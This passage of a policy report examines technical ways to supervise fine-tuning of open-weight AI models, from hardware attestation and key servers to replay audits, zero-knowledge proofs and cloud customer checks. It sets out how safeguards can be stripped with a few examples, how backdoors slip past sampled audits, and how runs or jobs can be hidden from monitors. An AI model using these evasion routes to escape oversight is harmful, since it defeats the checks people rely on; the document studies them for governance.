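Petrie and colleagues try to solve this with new hardware, in work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Their Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or flexHEG, would place each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt, sign or block it. Any attempt to tamper with the enclosure would erase its secrets, including the signing key, and could also blow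 tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Without the signing key, the machine could not attest, so no key server would send it another model.

The guarantee processor would also need a firmware update every few months, or it would stop the AI chip from working. These updates would let whoever sets the rules change them. The chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of governments could set them together, and this choice is left open by Petrie and colleagues. They want the design to be open source and to resist even a state's attempts to break it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

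A location check could give the supervisor some idea of a chip's surroundings in the meantime. In a secure version, a server at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip signs it with the same key it uses for attestation. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require newer AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors and estimates location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about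 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not a guarded data centre from a nearby office.

The proposed Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion of exported chips, according to the March 2026 committee version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Inspections, location signals or company attestations would all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). "Attestation" here apparently means a company's own statement, with no signature from the hardware. None of these options would show what software a chip is running.

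*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican published the defence bill's text on 8 December, with new limits on China's access to AI chips. If the Commerce Department chose location signals, exported chips would have to answer outside challenges, which attestation also requires. But a supervisor of fine-tuning would need a separate legal basis to ask what the chips were running.

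### Weights that are already public

A key server cannot control the use of weights that anyone can already download unencrypted, such as those of Llama, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because their users do not need a key. A locked release, like the hosted stage before release, therefore protects only abilities that no unencrypted model has yet.

Rules built into the chip could in principle cover plain weights too. A flexHEG could, for example, refuse to run computations above a certain size without a current licence, whatever the model. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that regulation should target chips because they are physical objects and very few companies make the advanced ones, whereas weights are as easy to copy as the encryption software whose export the United States failed to stop in the 1990s. Gomes also argues that restricting open-weight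 models would harm countries that can't train their own and push users towards foreign providers and unsupervised channels.

Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing. The most capable models would run only on attested machines, so that nobody could secretly copy them. Chips would also connect to an oversight body at regular intervals and lose some functions if they missed a deadline. Machines without a network connection could instead verify a licence locally and renew it periodically.

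The rule on training records would miss most of the fine-tuning that matters here. Gomes says as much about existing law, pointing out that removing safeguards takes so little computing that it falls below any threshold, but then proposes another threshold. Take a model with 7 billion weights and ten training examples of 500 text fragments each, read five times. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per fragment:

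$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 25{,}000 \approx 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP}$$

One B200 would finish this run in under two seconds at the speed it reached in Asad and Grunseid's unprotected training test. A threshold low enough to cover this run would also cover nearly everything else people do with AI processors.

Older chips weaken the argument further. Gomes accepts that they will keep working for years without these controls, and compares the transition to the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, when countries tolerated old equipment and regulated new production. The comparison works fairly well for frontier training, which needs thousands of the newest chips, but badly for fine-tuning, since one old graphics card is enough to strip the safeguards from a small model. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI.

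Locked weights shut out people who own old chips, because those chips can't attest and the key server won't send them a key. Many of these owners would be in the poorer countries that Gomes wants open models to serve.

### Leaks and the chip maker

Every machine that receives the key is a place from which the plain weights could escape. If someone extracts them once and publishes them, the supervisor can cut off that machine, but the published copy will work on any hardware from then on. The risk grows with the number of users. If each of *N* machines independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

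$$1-(1-p)^{N}$$

If each machine has a one in 10,000 chance of being broken into, the chance that at least one of 1,000 machines is broken into is about 10%. With 10,000 machines it is about 63%. These numbers are invented, and the real risk depends on how hard the hardware is to break and how much an attacker wants the model. The most popular models would presumably be installed on the most machines and also be the most tempting to steal. Cloud companies have used the same technology to protect their customers' data, but they haven't faced quite the same problem, because a break-in at one machine does not expose every other customer.

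The scheme also depends on the chip maker, because the supervisor accepts a report only from a chip the maker has certified. If a government ordered the maker to certify a fake chip, or a thief used a stolen certification key to do so, a program posing as that chip could pass every check and collect the weights. The supervisor would therefore be independent of the developer and the fine-tuner but not of Nvidia. Petrie and colleagues propose public designs and a supply chain monitored to the satisfaction of everyone who relies on it. As far as the published proposals show, no current AI chip offers these safeguards.

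Hardware attestation suits the current open-weight market poorly because most of the leading models come from China. A Chinese developer would have to trust American-designed chips with its weights, and it may not legally be able to buy some of those chips. A Chinese chip maker could certify its own processors, but then American developers and supervisors would have to trust that maker.

### Whether the model is still open

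Gomes defines an open-weight model as one that others can download, run and adapt without depending continually on a central provider. By this definition, a model that needs a key server is not open, because anyone may download the file but they cannot read it until the supervisor agrees. The same is true of the most capable models under Gomes's own proposal, which would tie them to attested machines.

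Users would keep some benefits of open models. They could train on private data on their own premises, and the developer could not change their model without their knowledge. But they could no longer examine the weights directly, merge them with another model, or use a training method the supervisor had not approved. Depending on the policy, a locked model might have been no more useful to Hugging Face against its intruders than the restricted commercial models were.

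Users would also depend on the supervisor's survival and good faith. If its server closed, or a government ordered it to stop serving some country, their models would stop working as soon as their current keys expired. Petrie and colleagues mention giving another state irrevocable private use of a model, which would remove this dependence. But a supervisor that can't withdraw a key can't respond to abuse. Gomes suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, keeping a public log that nobody can secretly alter, and making the rules expire unless governments renew them. These measures would make the shutdown power harder to abuse, but also slower to use in an emergency.

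In practice, a locked release is more like a hosted service running on the customer's own machines than an open-weight model. It could still be a step towards openness for a developer that would otherwise keep its model closed. A developer that would otherwise publish plain weights has much less reason to choose it, since its users can go to a competitor.

### Where attestation would work

For hosted fine-tuning, a signed report from the hardware would show that the promised screening program was running, which the host's own log can't prove.

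The full scheme is best suited to the cloud. Azure and Google Cloud already sell protected machines, and the compute provider keeps the fine-tuner away from the hardware. The supervisor has to trust the provider not to help a customer break in, but inspecting a few large data centres is much easier than inspecting thousands of offices.

Fine-tuners with their own hardware could use the scheme today if their chips support it, and honest ones might accept it to get a model they could not otherwise have. To guard against a determined hardware owner, though, the supervisor would need something like the flexHEG enclosure. The supervisor could withhold its keys from fine-tuners in a country that does not cooperate, who would then have to steal the weights, persuade someone abroad to leak them, or wait for a plain model of similar ability.

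## Records and proofs of what a training run did

An ordinary open-weight model has no key for a supervisor to withhold, but a fine-tuner could supply evidence of which starting weights and data a training run used and whether the recorded steps lead to the finished model. Some methods require the supervisor to see the data and weights, while others keep both private.

### Committing to data and weights

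A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash, the same sort of fingerprint that a chip signs in an attestation report. For data *x*, the fine-tuner picks a long random number *r*, called a salt, and publishes

$$c = \mathrm{Hash}(x \,\|\, r)$$

where ‖ means joining the two end to end. To open the commitment later, the fine-tuner reveals *x* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash. A commitment is binding, because the fine-tuner can't find different data that gives the same *c*. It is also hiding, because *c* tells an outsider nothing useful about *x*. Without the salt, someone who suspected that a file held a particular patient's record could hash that record and look for a match.

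For a dataset, the fine-tuner can commit to each record and arrange the commitments in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the fine-tuner to the whole dataset. To show that one record belongs to a set of 20,000, the fine-tuner reveals that record, its salt and about 15 other hashes, and keeps the remaining records private. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes similar commitments to model weights, which let the fine-tuner later reveal chosen parts of a model and prove that they match the commitment.

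Commitments would stop a fine-tuner from swapping files after an inspection, but a commitment to a dataset does not show that anyone trained on it. The supervisor also needs evidence linking the data and starting weights to the finished model.

### Logs that someone else can replay

One approach is to keep a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a log of intermediate weights, the data behind each of them, signatures of that data, and the training settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which suggests a regulator as a possible checker, states the test formally. With θ for the saved weights, *x* for the data used next and *g* for the training rule, the log is valid if

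$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\ g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights. The checker restarts training from each saved point and tests whether the resulting weights are within ε of the next saved weights.

The tolerance ε is there because two machines that correctly run the same training rarely produce exactly the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 for (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 for 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Different AI processors split long sums into parts differently, so their results can differ.

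The tolerance also leaves room for cheating, because a dishonest trainer could stay within it at every step and still accumulate a hidden change. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2022 analysis of the scheme's security, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, for this danger. A related method from 2023, proof-of-training-data, focuses on showing which data produced a model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) objects that both methods give only probabilistic evidence and could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, because a few data points are enough to plant one. The same objection applies to removing safeguards, which Qi and colleagues did with ten examples.

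Donaghy and colleagues eliminated the tolerance by writing software that does every sum in the same order on every type of processor. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights from scratch. Anyone can replay a chosen step on an ordinary processor, a consumer Nvidia card or an Apple chip and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Training was about five times slower than with standard software.

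ReplayAudit gets exact results with less overhead because the auditor uses the same type of processor and the same software as the trainer. It slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly.

### How many steps to check

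Replaying a whole run costs about as much as the run itself, so a supervisor would normally check a random sample of steps. If *k* of *n* steps are false and the supervisor samples *m* of them, the chance of missing every false step is about

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{m}$$

The table applies this to a run of 1,000 steps. The true chances of detection are slightly higher if the supervisor never picks the same step twice.

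| False steps | 10 checked | 50 checked | 100 checked | 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a trainer who cheats throughout, such as a host that skips a tenth of the work to save money, but badly against a fine-tuner who wants to remove safeguards. Ten harmful examples fit into one batch, so training on them five times takes five steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, a 10% check would miss all five about 61% of the time.

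The fine-tuner also has to commit to the whole log before learning which steps the supervisor will check. In the full ReplayAudit design, the choice of steps depends on a public random number that appears only after the fine-tuner has sealed the log. The working prototype used locally generated random numbers instead.

Xia and colleagues tested the prototype on a 100-step run with three planted deceptions: a false report of the model's error, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. The auditor sampled ten steps and rejected the log at the eighth, where the trainer had reported that the weights did not move, but replaying the step moved them. Training took about six minutes, and the audit took less than two and a half.

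A random draw of ten steps would have included at least one of the three false steps only about 26% of the time. ReplayAudit instead took eight of its ten samples from the 15 steps with the most unusual reported figures. This works for only some kinds of cheating. In 200-step runs where the trainer had quadrupled the size of five updates, a 90% chance of sampling at least one of them took 19 samples, compared with 74 for a random draw. Where the trainer had skipped five updates, two runs out of three needed 92 samples for the same chance. The trainer also supplies the figures that guide the search, so a trainer who understands the method could smooth out the unusual ones.

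### Replay inside protected hardware

ReplayAudit's auditor sees the training data and the weights, which many fine-tuners would refuse to show. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, runs the replay in a trusted execution environment on the trainer's side and releases only the verification result. It was designed for customers who want to check a hosting service, so a supervisor would take the customer's place.

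The protected memory in AFTUNE's tests held 16 gigabytes, too little for training a large model. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering, for example, four of the model's layers and eight training steps. During training, the host records the numbers passed between neighbouring groups of layers, both forward (activations) and backward (gradients). At intervals, it also saves the weights and the running averages that some training methods keep. The host keeps all these records and sends hashes of them to the checker.

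After training, the checker chooses some blocks. For each one, the protected environment loads the recorded inputs and checks that they match the hashes. It then repeats the forward calculation, the corrections and the weight update, and compares its results with the record. Neighbouring blocks share their boundary records, so checking one block helps confirm the next, and the chain ends at the published hash of the base model and the customer's own data.

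The costs below are for training all the weights on 2,048 examples. The ranges cover different block sizes.

| | Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of training | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Stored records | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Time to check one block | 21–76 seconds | 30–122 seconds |

These figures are for a simple training method. With AdamW, a more common method that requires saving more data, the slowdown for Llama rose from 21% to 33% at the same block size. Training an adapter had a smaller slowdown, about 16%, but still produced 115 gigabytes of records. At that rate, one pass over 20,000 examples would produce more than a terabyte. The Llama run lasted 76 seconds, but checking all its blocks one after another would take well over an hour, though several protected environments could share the work.

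AFTUNE allows for rounding differences, so it could in principle have the same weakness as proof-of-learning. In the paper's experiments, the smallest weight changes found that would plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in training, which is reassuring, at least for the attacks tested.

A bigger problem for supervision is that the fine-tuner may choose harmful data. If a host secretly poisons a tenth of the training examples, AFTUNE's checker has a calculated 98% chance of detecting it by sampling a tenth of the blocks where data enters the model. This works because the customer hashed the correct data beforehand. When the fine-tuner chooses the data, a supervisor has no correct copy to compare it with, so a fine-tuner who commits to harmful examples from the start would pass every check. The protected environment could also screen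 the examples, but screening would have the same weaknesses as in a locked release.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it. It needs no protected hardware and can cover every step instead of a sample.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. To check the claim that *C* = *AB*, someone can pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

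$$C\,r = A\,(B\,r)$$

Multiplying a grid by one column is much faster than multiplying two grids. If the numbers are whole numbers modulo a prime *q* and *C* is wrong anywhere, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/*q*. The systems below use primes of about 254 bits, so this probability is negligible. They run a related test, the sumcheck protocol, on commitments to the grids, so the checker never sees the grids. For functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table.

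Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, because the prover has to redo the calculation in this exact arithmetic and account for every intermediate number. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Newer systems handle much larger models, partly by proving only the training of an adapter.

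| System | What it proves | Largest model reported | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLoRA | One adapter training step on one example | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds a step, plus 156–554 for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Adapter training on a committed dataset | Not reported | 17–31 seconds a step |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

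*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on a single processor. Verifying each proof took less than four seconds. But according to Xia and colleagues, proving such a step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For the drug company with 20,000 records in the earlier example, proving one pass with one record per step would take between 28 and 58 days, not counting the commitments. The company could use many processors at once, but it would still pay for all that machine time. The leading open-weight models also have far more than 13 billion weights.

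The faster figures come from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025). Its system ties the proof to a list of data sources, licences and quotas, so a supervisor could confirm, for example, that a source supplied no more than its permitted share of the examples. It also merges the proofs for individual steps into one certificate of about 4 to 6 megabytes. The survey by Xia and colleagues lists no model size for these timings, so the timings are not strong evidence that proving has become ten times faster.

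Liang and colleagues prove a test result instead of the training itself, which avoids the computation that proving the training would require. The auditor chooses a measure, such as a score for refusing harmful requests, and the trainer commits to the finished weights. The auditor then reveals the test questions, and the trainer proves what the committed model scored on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't tune the model to the questions or substitute a better-behaved one. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The reported proof times are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs, so a complete proof might take longer.

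The method is useful when the fine-tuner keeps the weights private. It is unnecessary for a published model, because the supervisor can download the weights and test them. The method could miss a backdoor like the one Qi and colleagues built, unless the auditor's tests happened to include the secret phrase. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating a certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

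### Limits on how far the weights move

A supervisor could also ignore the training and limit the difference between the original weights and the new ones. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, assume that the original developer publishes a commitment to the base model, the fine-tuner publishes one to the derivative, and the supervisor sets a limit on the change. For each grid of weights, the change is Δ = *W*\* − *W*₀, where *W*₀ holds the old weights and *W*\* the new. The limit can take three forms:

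$$\|\Delta\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}^2}\le\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(\Delta)\le r, \qquad \|\Delta\|_0\le k$$

The norm limit caps the overall size of the change but allows every weight to move a little. In a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, moving each weight by 0.0005 gives a norm of about 2. The rank limit requires Δ to be the product of two thin grids with an inner dimension of at most *r*, which is the form of a LoRA adapter. The sparsity limit caps the number of weights that change, whatever the size of each change.

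The proofs again rely on random tests of committed numbers. To show that Δ is within the rank limit, the fine-tuner writes it as a polynomial, commits to the *r* pieces that should add up to it, and shows that the polynomial equals the sum of the pieces at a random point. A change of higher rank would almost never pass this test.

Shang and colleagues tested the scheme on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The proof for the whole model was 1.7 megabytes and took about six minutes to produce on one processor core and about a hundredth of a second to check. The prototype simulated part of the cryptography, so proofs from a finished system could differ in size and in the time they take to produce and check.

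The prototype caught all 500 attempts to pass off a rank-16 change as rank 8, and 498 of 500 changes that exceeded the norm limit, ε, by 50%. The second result is hard to reconcile with the published method, which adds up the changes with random plus and minus signs 40 times and rejects the model if any total exceeds about 4.4ε. For a change of size 1.5ε, each total would exceed that threshold about 0.3% of the time, so 40 totals should catch roughly one violation in eight. Perhaps the prototype used a stricter threshold, but a supervisor would need the discrepancy explained before relying on the norm test.

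Proof that a fine-tuning run stayed within any of these limits reveals little about how the model will behave. A rank limit loose enough for ordinary adapters also allows adapters trained to remove safeguards. A norm limit restricts the change in the model's outputs to at most *L*ε, where *L* measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Shang and colleagues concede that this bound can be conservative. If *L* is large, the model could still answer requests it previously refused even when ε is small, and a supervisor who kept reducing ε would eventually block useful fine-tuning too. The limits would be more useful for confirming a specific promise, such as that a fine-tuner left most of an approved model unchanged.

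Their main advantage is that they don't depend on a truthful training history. If a fine-tuner hides 50 of the steps that produced the finished model, Δ still includes the effects of those steps.

### Runs that nobody declares

Suppose a company fine-tunes a medical assistant, commits to the full record of the run and passes a complete audit. It then trains a second copy of the base model on ten harmful examples. The medical assistant's records are still complete and correct, but they contain no trace of the second run. A legal duty to record every run would not solve this, because the supervisor has no independent list of runs to compare with the records.

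The supervisor could try to account for all of the machine's time. If the declared runs took 20 hours of a day, the supervisor could ask what the machine did in the other four. But the two-second run in the earlier calculation would take only about 0.002% of a day, so an ordinary pause between jobs would hide it.

Demanding evidence for each model seems more promising than demanding it for each machine. Hosting services, model hubs and hospitals could refuse any derivative without a valid record, which would leave fewer places to host or use an undeclared model. But someone who removes a model's safeguards for their own use, or passes the model to friends, never has to present a record. AFTUNE can also record hashes while a model answers requests, so that a customer can later confirm that an answer came from the audited model. This recording slowed the two language models by 4% to 15%. The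 researchers advise using 32-bit numbers for it, because rounding errors in the usual 16-bit format could conceal tampering.

Even a complete and honest record does not show that the model is safe. Xia and colleagues did not design ReplayAudit to catch harmful data that the trainer declared. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on everyday instructions, it became less safe than the original, yet a perfect proof would have certified that training run. The supervisor would still have to judge the data and test the resulting model.

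### Who would produce the evidence

Hosting services have the clearest reason to keep such records, because their customers want to know that they got the training they paid for. The host already holds the data and weights, so replaying a sample inside its own data centre reveals nothing new to it.

A company that fine-tunes on rented cloud machines might produce the records if its buyers asked for them, and the compute provider could hold the sealed log. A hospital or drug company that fine-tunes on its own hardware might accept the extra work of proving something about a model if that let it avoid uploading confidential data. The people the supervisor most wants to find, those removing safeguards, have no such reason to cooperate.

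Zero-knowledge proofs have an unusual advantage when the fine-tuner works in a country that does not cooperate, because a supervisor abroad can check them without visiting the machines or trusting the chipmaker. A company in such a country could use them to sell to cautious foreign buyers. But a fine-tuner who doesn't need those buyers can publish the weights without a proof.

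## Checks by companies that rent out computing power

Compute providers bill customers for every hour of processor time, so they have something close to the independent list of fine-tuning runs that a supervisor lacks. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want them to check who their customers are and report certain uses to a government. The main difficulty is that most fine-tuning runs are far too small to stand out.

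### From bank checks to compute checks

Banks must verify their customers' identities before serving them, a process known as a know-your-customer check. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to run similar checks on customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. Providers would collect identity information, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match high-risk profiles drawn up by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the government could tell a provider to refuse a customer.

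The threshold would be a total number of operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour (one processor for one hour) and can easily convert chip-hours to operations. Egan and Heim also think renting gives a government finer control than exporting, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip after selling it abroad.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the provider also check whether a customer's declared use matches what the machines are doing. The provider could slow, pause or stop the work of a customer who broke the rules.

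Both proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and deliberately exempt small customers. Using them to supervise fine-tuning means applying them to jobs millions of times smaller than those they were designed for.

A compute provider is usually neither the original developer nor the fine-tuner, so it could act as an independent supervisor or report to one. But some providers, including Google and Amazon, also publish open-weight models. When a customer fine-tunes Google's Gemma on Google's cloud, the provider is also the original developer. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close ties to an AI company has a strong incentive to collude with it on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and perhaps licences for providers.

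### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what they know about their customers' work. The table summarises the result.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the customer | Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it, with false details |
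| For billing | Number and type of processors, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| About the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, at a cost in speed |
| About each machine | How busy the processors and their memory are | Some do | To some extent, at a cost in speed |
| About the job itself | Program, training data, settings | No | The provider doesn't see it |

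The billing data alone sets an upper limit on what a customer can have done. If *n* processors each sustain *s* operations a second for *t* seconds, no job on them can have used more than

$$C_{\max} = n \times s \times t$$

Eight processors that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second can perform at most about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations in a day. A provider can refine this estimate with power readings, or with counters inside the chips that record how many instructions they have executed. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it works even when the provider doesn't know what the job is.

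Providers promise not to look at a customer's program or data, except to keep their machines running or when the law compels them. So they can't check whether the customer's training examples are medical questions or instructions for making weapons. To prove what kind of examples they are without revealing them, the customer would need a trusted execution environment.

### Sorting the jobs

The next task is to work out what kind of job a customer is running, which is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which the provider first lists which of its hardware set-ups could train a frontier model within a reasonable time and budget. It then runs known jobs on each set-up, records the power use, traffic and processor activity, and uses these recordings to set thresholds or to train a classifier, a small AI model that sorts jobs into categories.

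When a customer asks for one of the listed set-ups, the provider verifies their identity and asks what they plan to do. Once the job is running, the classifier compares the job's activity with what the customer declared. The provider investigates further where that would help, especially if the classifier is unsure. A frontier training run should be fairly easy to recognise. As of 2024, Heim and colleagues expected such a run to keep tens of thousands of processors steadily busy, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet.

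A customer who rents eight processors never goes through this process, because eight processors can't train a frontier model and so aren't on the list. To cover fine-tuning, the provider would have to list nearly everything it sells and judge far more jobs from much shorter recordings.

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs an AI job used. The classifiers were trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubt that a commercial cloud would match this accuracy, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At that rate, a provider running 100,000 jobs a day would misjudge 5,000 of them.

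Heim and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate category, but they say classifying workloads is likely feasible only for large-scale training from scratch and large-scale inference (running a finished model to get answers). In principle, fine-tuning and inference leave different traces. Fine-tuning, like other training, computes an answer and then works backwards through the model to correct the weights. Processors that share this work usually exchange their corrections at every step. The load on processors running a chatbot rises and falls with demand, and they send answers over the internet all day.

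Common fine-tuning methods probably blur these differences. An adapter has so few trainable weights that the exchange of corrections might hardly show in the network traffic. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model spends much of its time writing answers, which is inference. Some inference also resembles training. For example, a company that runs a model over a million stored documents overnight keeps its processors steadily busy and sends nothing to any user.

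A customer could also disguise a job, for example by adding pauses or dummy traffic. Heim and colleagues expect this to waste computing power, and think the waste might be too expensive in a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. But someone fine-tuning a model loses very little if a three-hour job takes nine hours.

Even a perfect classifier would report only that somebody had fine-tuned a model, because the arithmetic is the same for harmful and harmless data.

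### Three hours on one processor

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token (a fragment of text) comes from the two stages of training. On the way to the answer, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Going backwards takes about twice as much work, because the program has to compute a correction for each weight and also pass the error on to the layer before. For *N* weights and *D* tokens, training takes about

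$$C \approx 6ND$$

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, which is roughly 7.5 million English words:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for Nvidia's H100 processor, this takes one processor 2.9 hours. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which implies a speed of about 210 trillion operations a second for each processor. At that speed, the job would take five and a half hours. Training an adapter would take less time at either speed, because the program can skip the corrections for nearly all the original weights, which reduces the six operations to about four.

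President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set 10²⁶ operations as the size at which developers had to report a training run. The example is smaller by a factor of

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4.2 \times 10^{18}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{7}$$

or about 24 million. Removing safeguards can take far less data than this. With this model, the earlier ten-example run would take about 10¹⁶ operations, or 26 seconds of one H100's time.

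A government could lower the threshold, but a threshold low enough to catch the 2.9-hour job would cover everyone who rents a single H100 for an afternoon. That would include many developers who do not work on frontier AI, whom Egan and Heim want the threshold to spare.

### When the weights do not fit

Memory use gives the provider a better chance of noticing people who fine-tune the largest models. Thinking Machines' open-weight model Inkling has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token. Only those 41 billion count towards the arithmetic, so fine-tuning it on the same 10 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than for the 70-billion-weight model. But the processors have to hold all 975 billion weights, which take up 1,950 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each.

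The table gives the memory each model needs and the fewest 80-gigabyte processors that could provide it. The first two rows leave out working memory. The last row assumes 16 bytes per weight, which is enough for the weights, their corrections and the running averages used by a common training method.

| | 70 billion weights | Inkling, 975 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 140 GB, 2 processors | 1,950 GB, 25 processors |
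| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 35 GB, 1 processor | 488 GB, 7 processors |
| Retraining every weight | 1,120 GB, 14 processors | 15,600 GB, 195 processors |

Few people own 25 such processors, let alone 195, so many who want to fine-tune a model like Inkling will have to rent them. A provider could spot these customers from its billing records alone. A rule could require identity checks for anyone who rents, say, two terabytes of linked processor memory, however briefly they use it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous capability in larger models, so the rule would cover the models where supervision matters most.

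However, a memory limit would also cover everyone who just runs a large model, because inference needs the same weights in memory. Fine-tuners could stay under the limit by compressing the weights to 4 bits and training an adapter, which might take only one machine with eight processors. Newer processors also have more memory, so the limit would need regular updates, as a compute threshold would.

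Someone willing to wait may be able to fine-tune a model without a cluster. Servers with two terabytes of ordinary memory are on general sale, and a program can keep the weights there and feed them to one processor a layer at a time. If the connection carries 50 gigabytes a second, moving all of Inkling's weights takes 39 seconds. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens in 100 steps, with one pass forwards and one backwards per step, would require moving them 200 times, which would take a little over two hours. Real software would be slower, and getting it to work takes skill. Even so, limited memory makes renting more convenient for owners of modest hardware but doesn't force them to rent.

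### What American law requires

The US government came closest to requiring these checks in January 2024. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. They would have to record each customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and identify the account's ultimate owner. They would have to verify foreign customers' identities before opening their accounts. They would also have to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used. Every year, they would have to certify that their checks were up to date and report how often they had failed to verify someone.

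The draft also required a report whenever a deal with a foreign customer could result in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues give the reporting threshold as 10²⁶ operations, which would have excluded practically all fine-tuning. The identity checks applied to foreign accounts of any size, which makes them more useful for supervising fine-tuners, but they were also more controversial. According to Heim and colleagues, critics called such broad checks ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy, and harmful to American providers' competitiveness.

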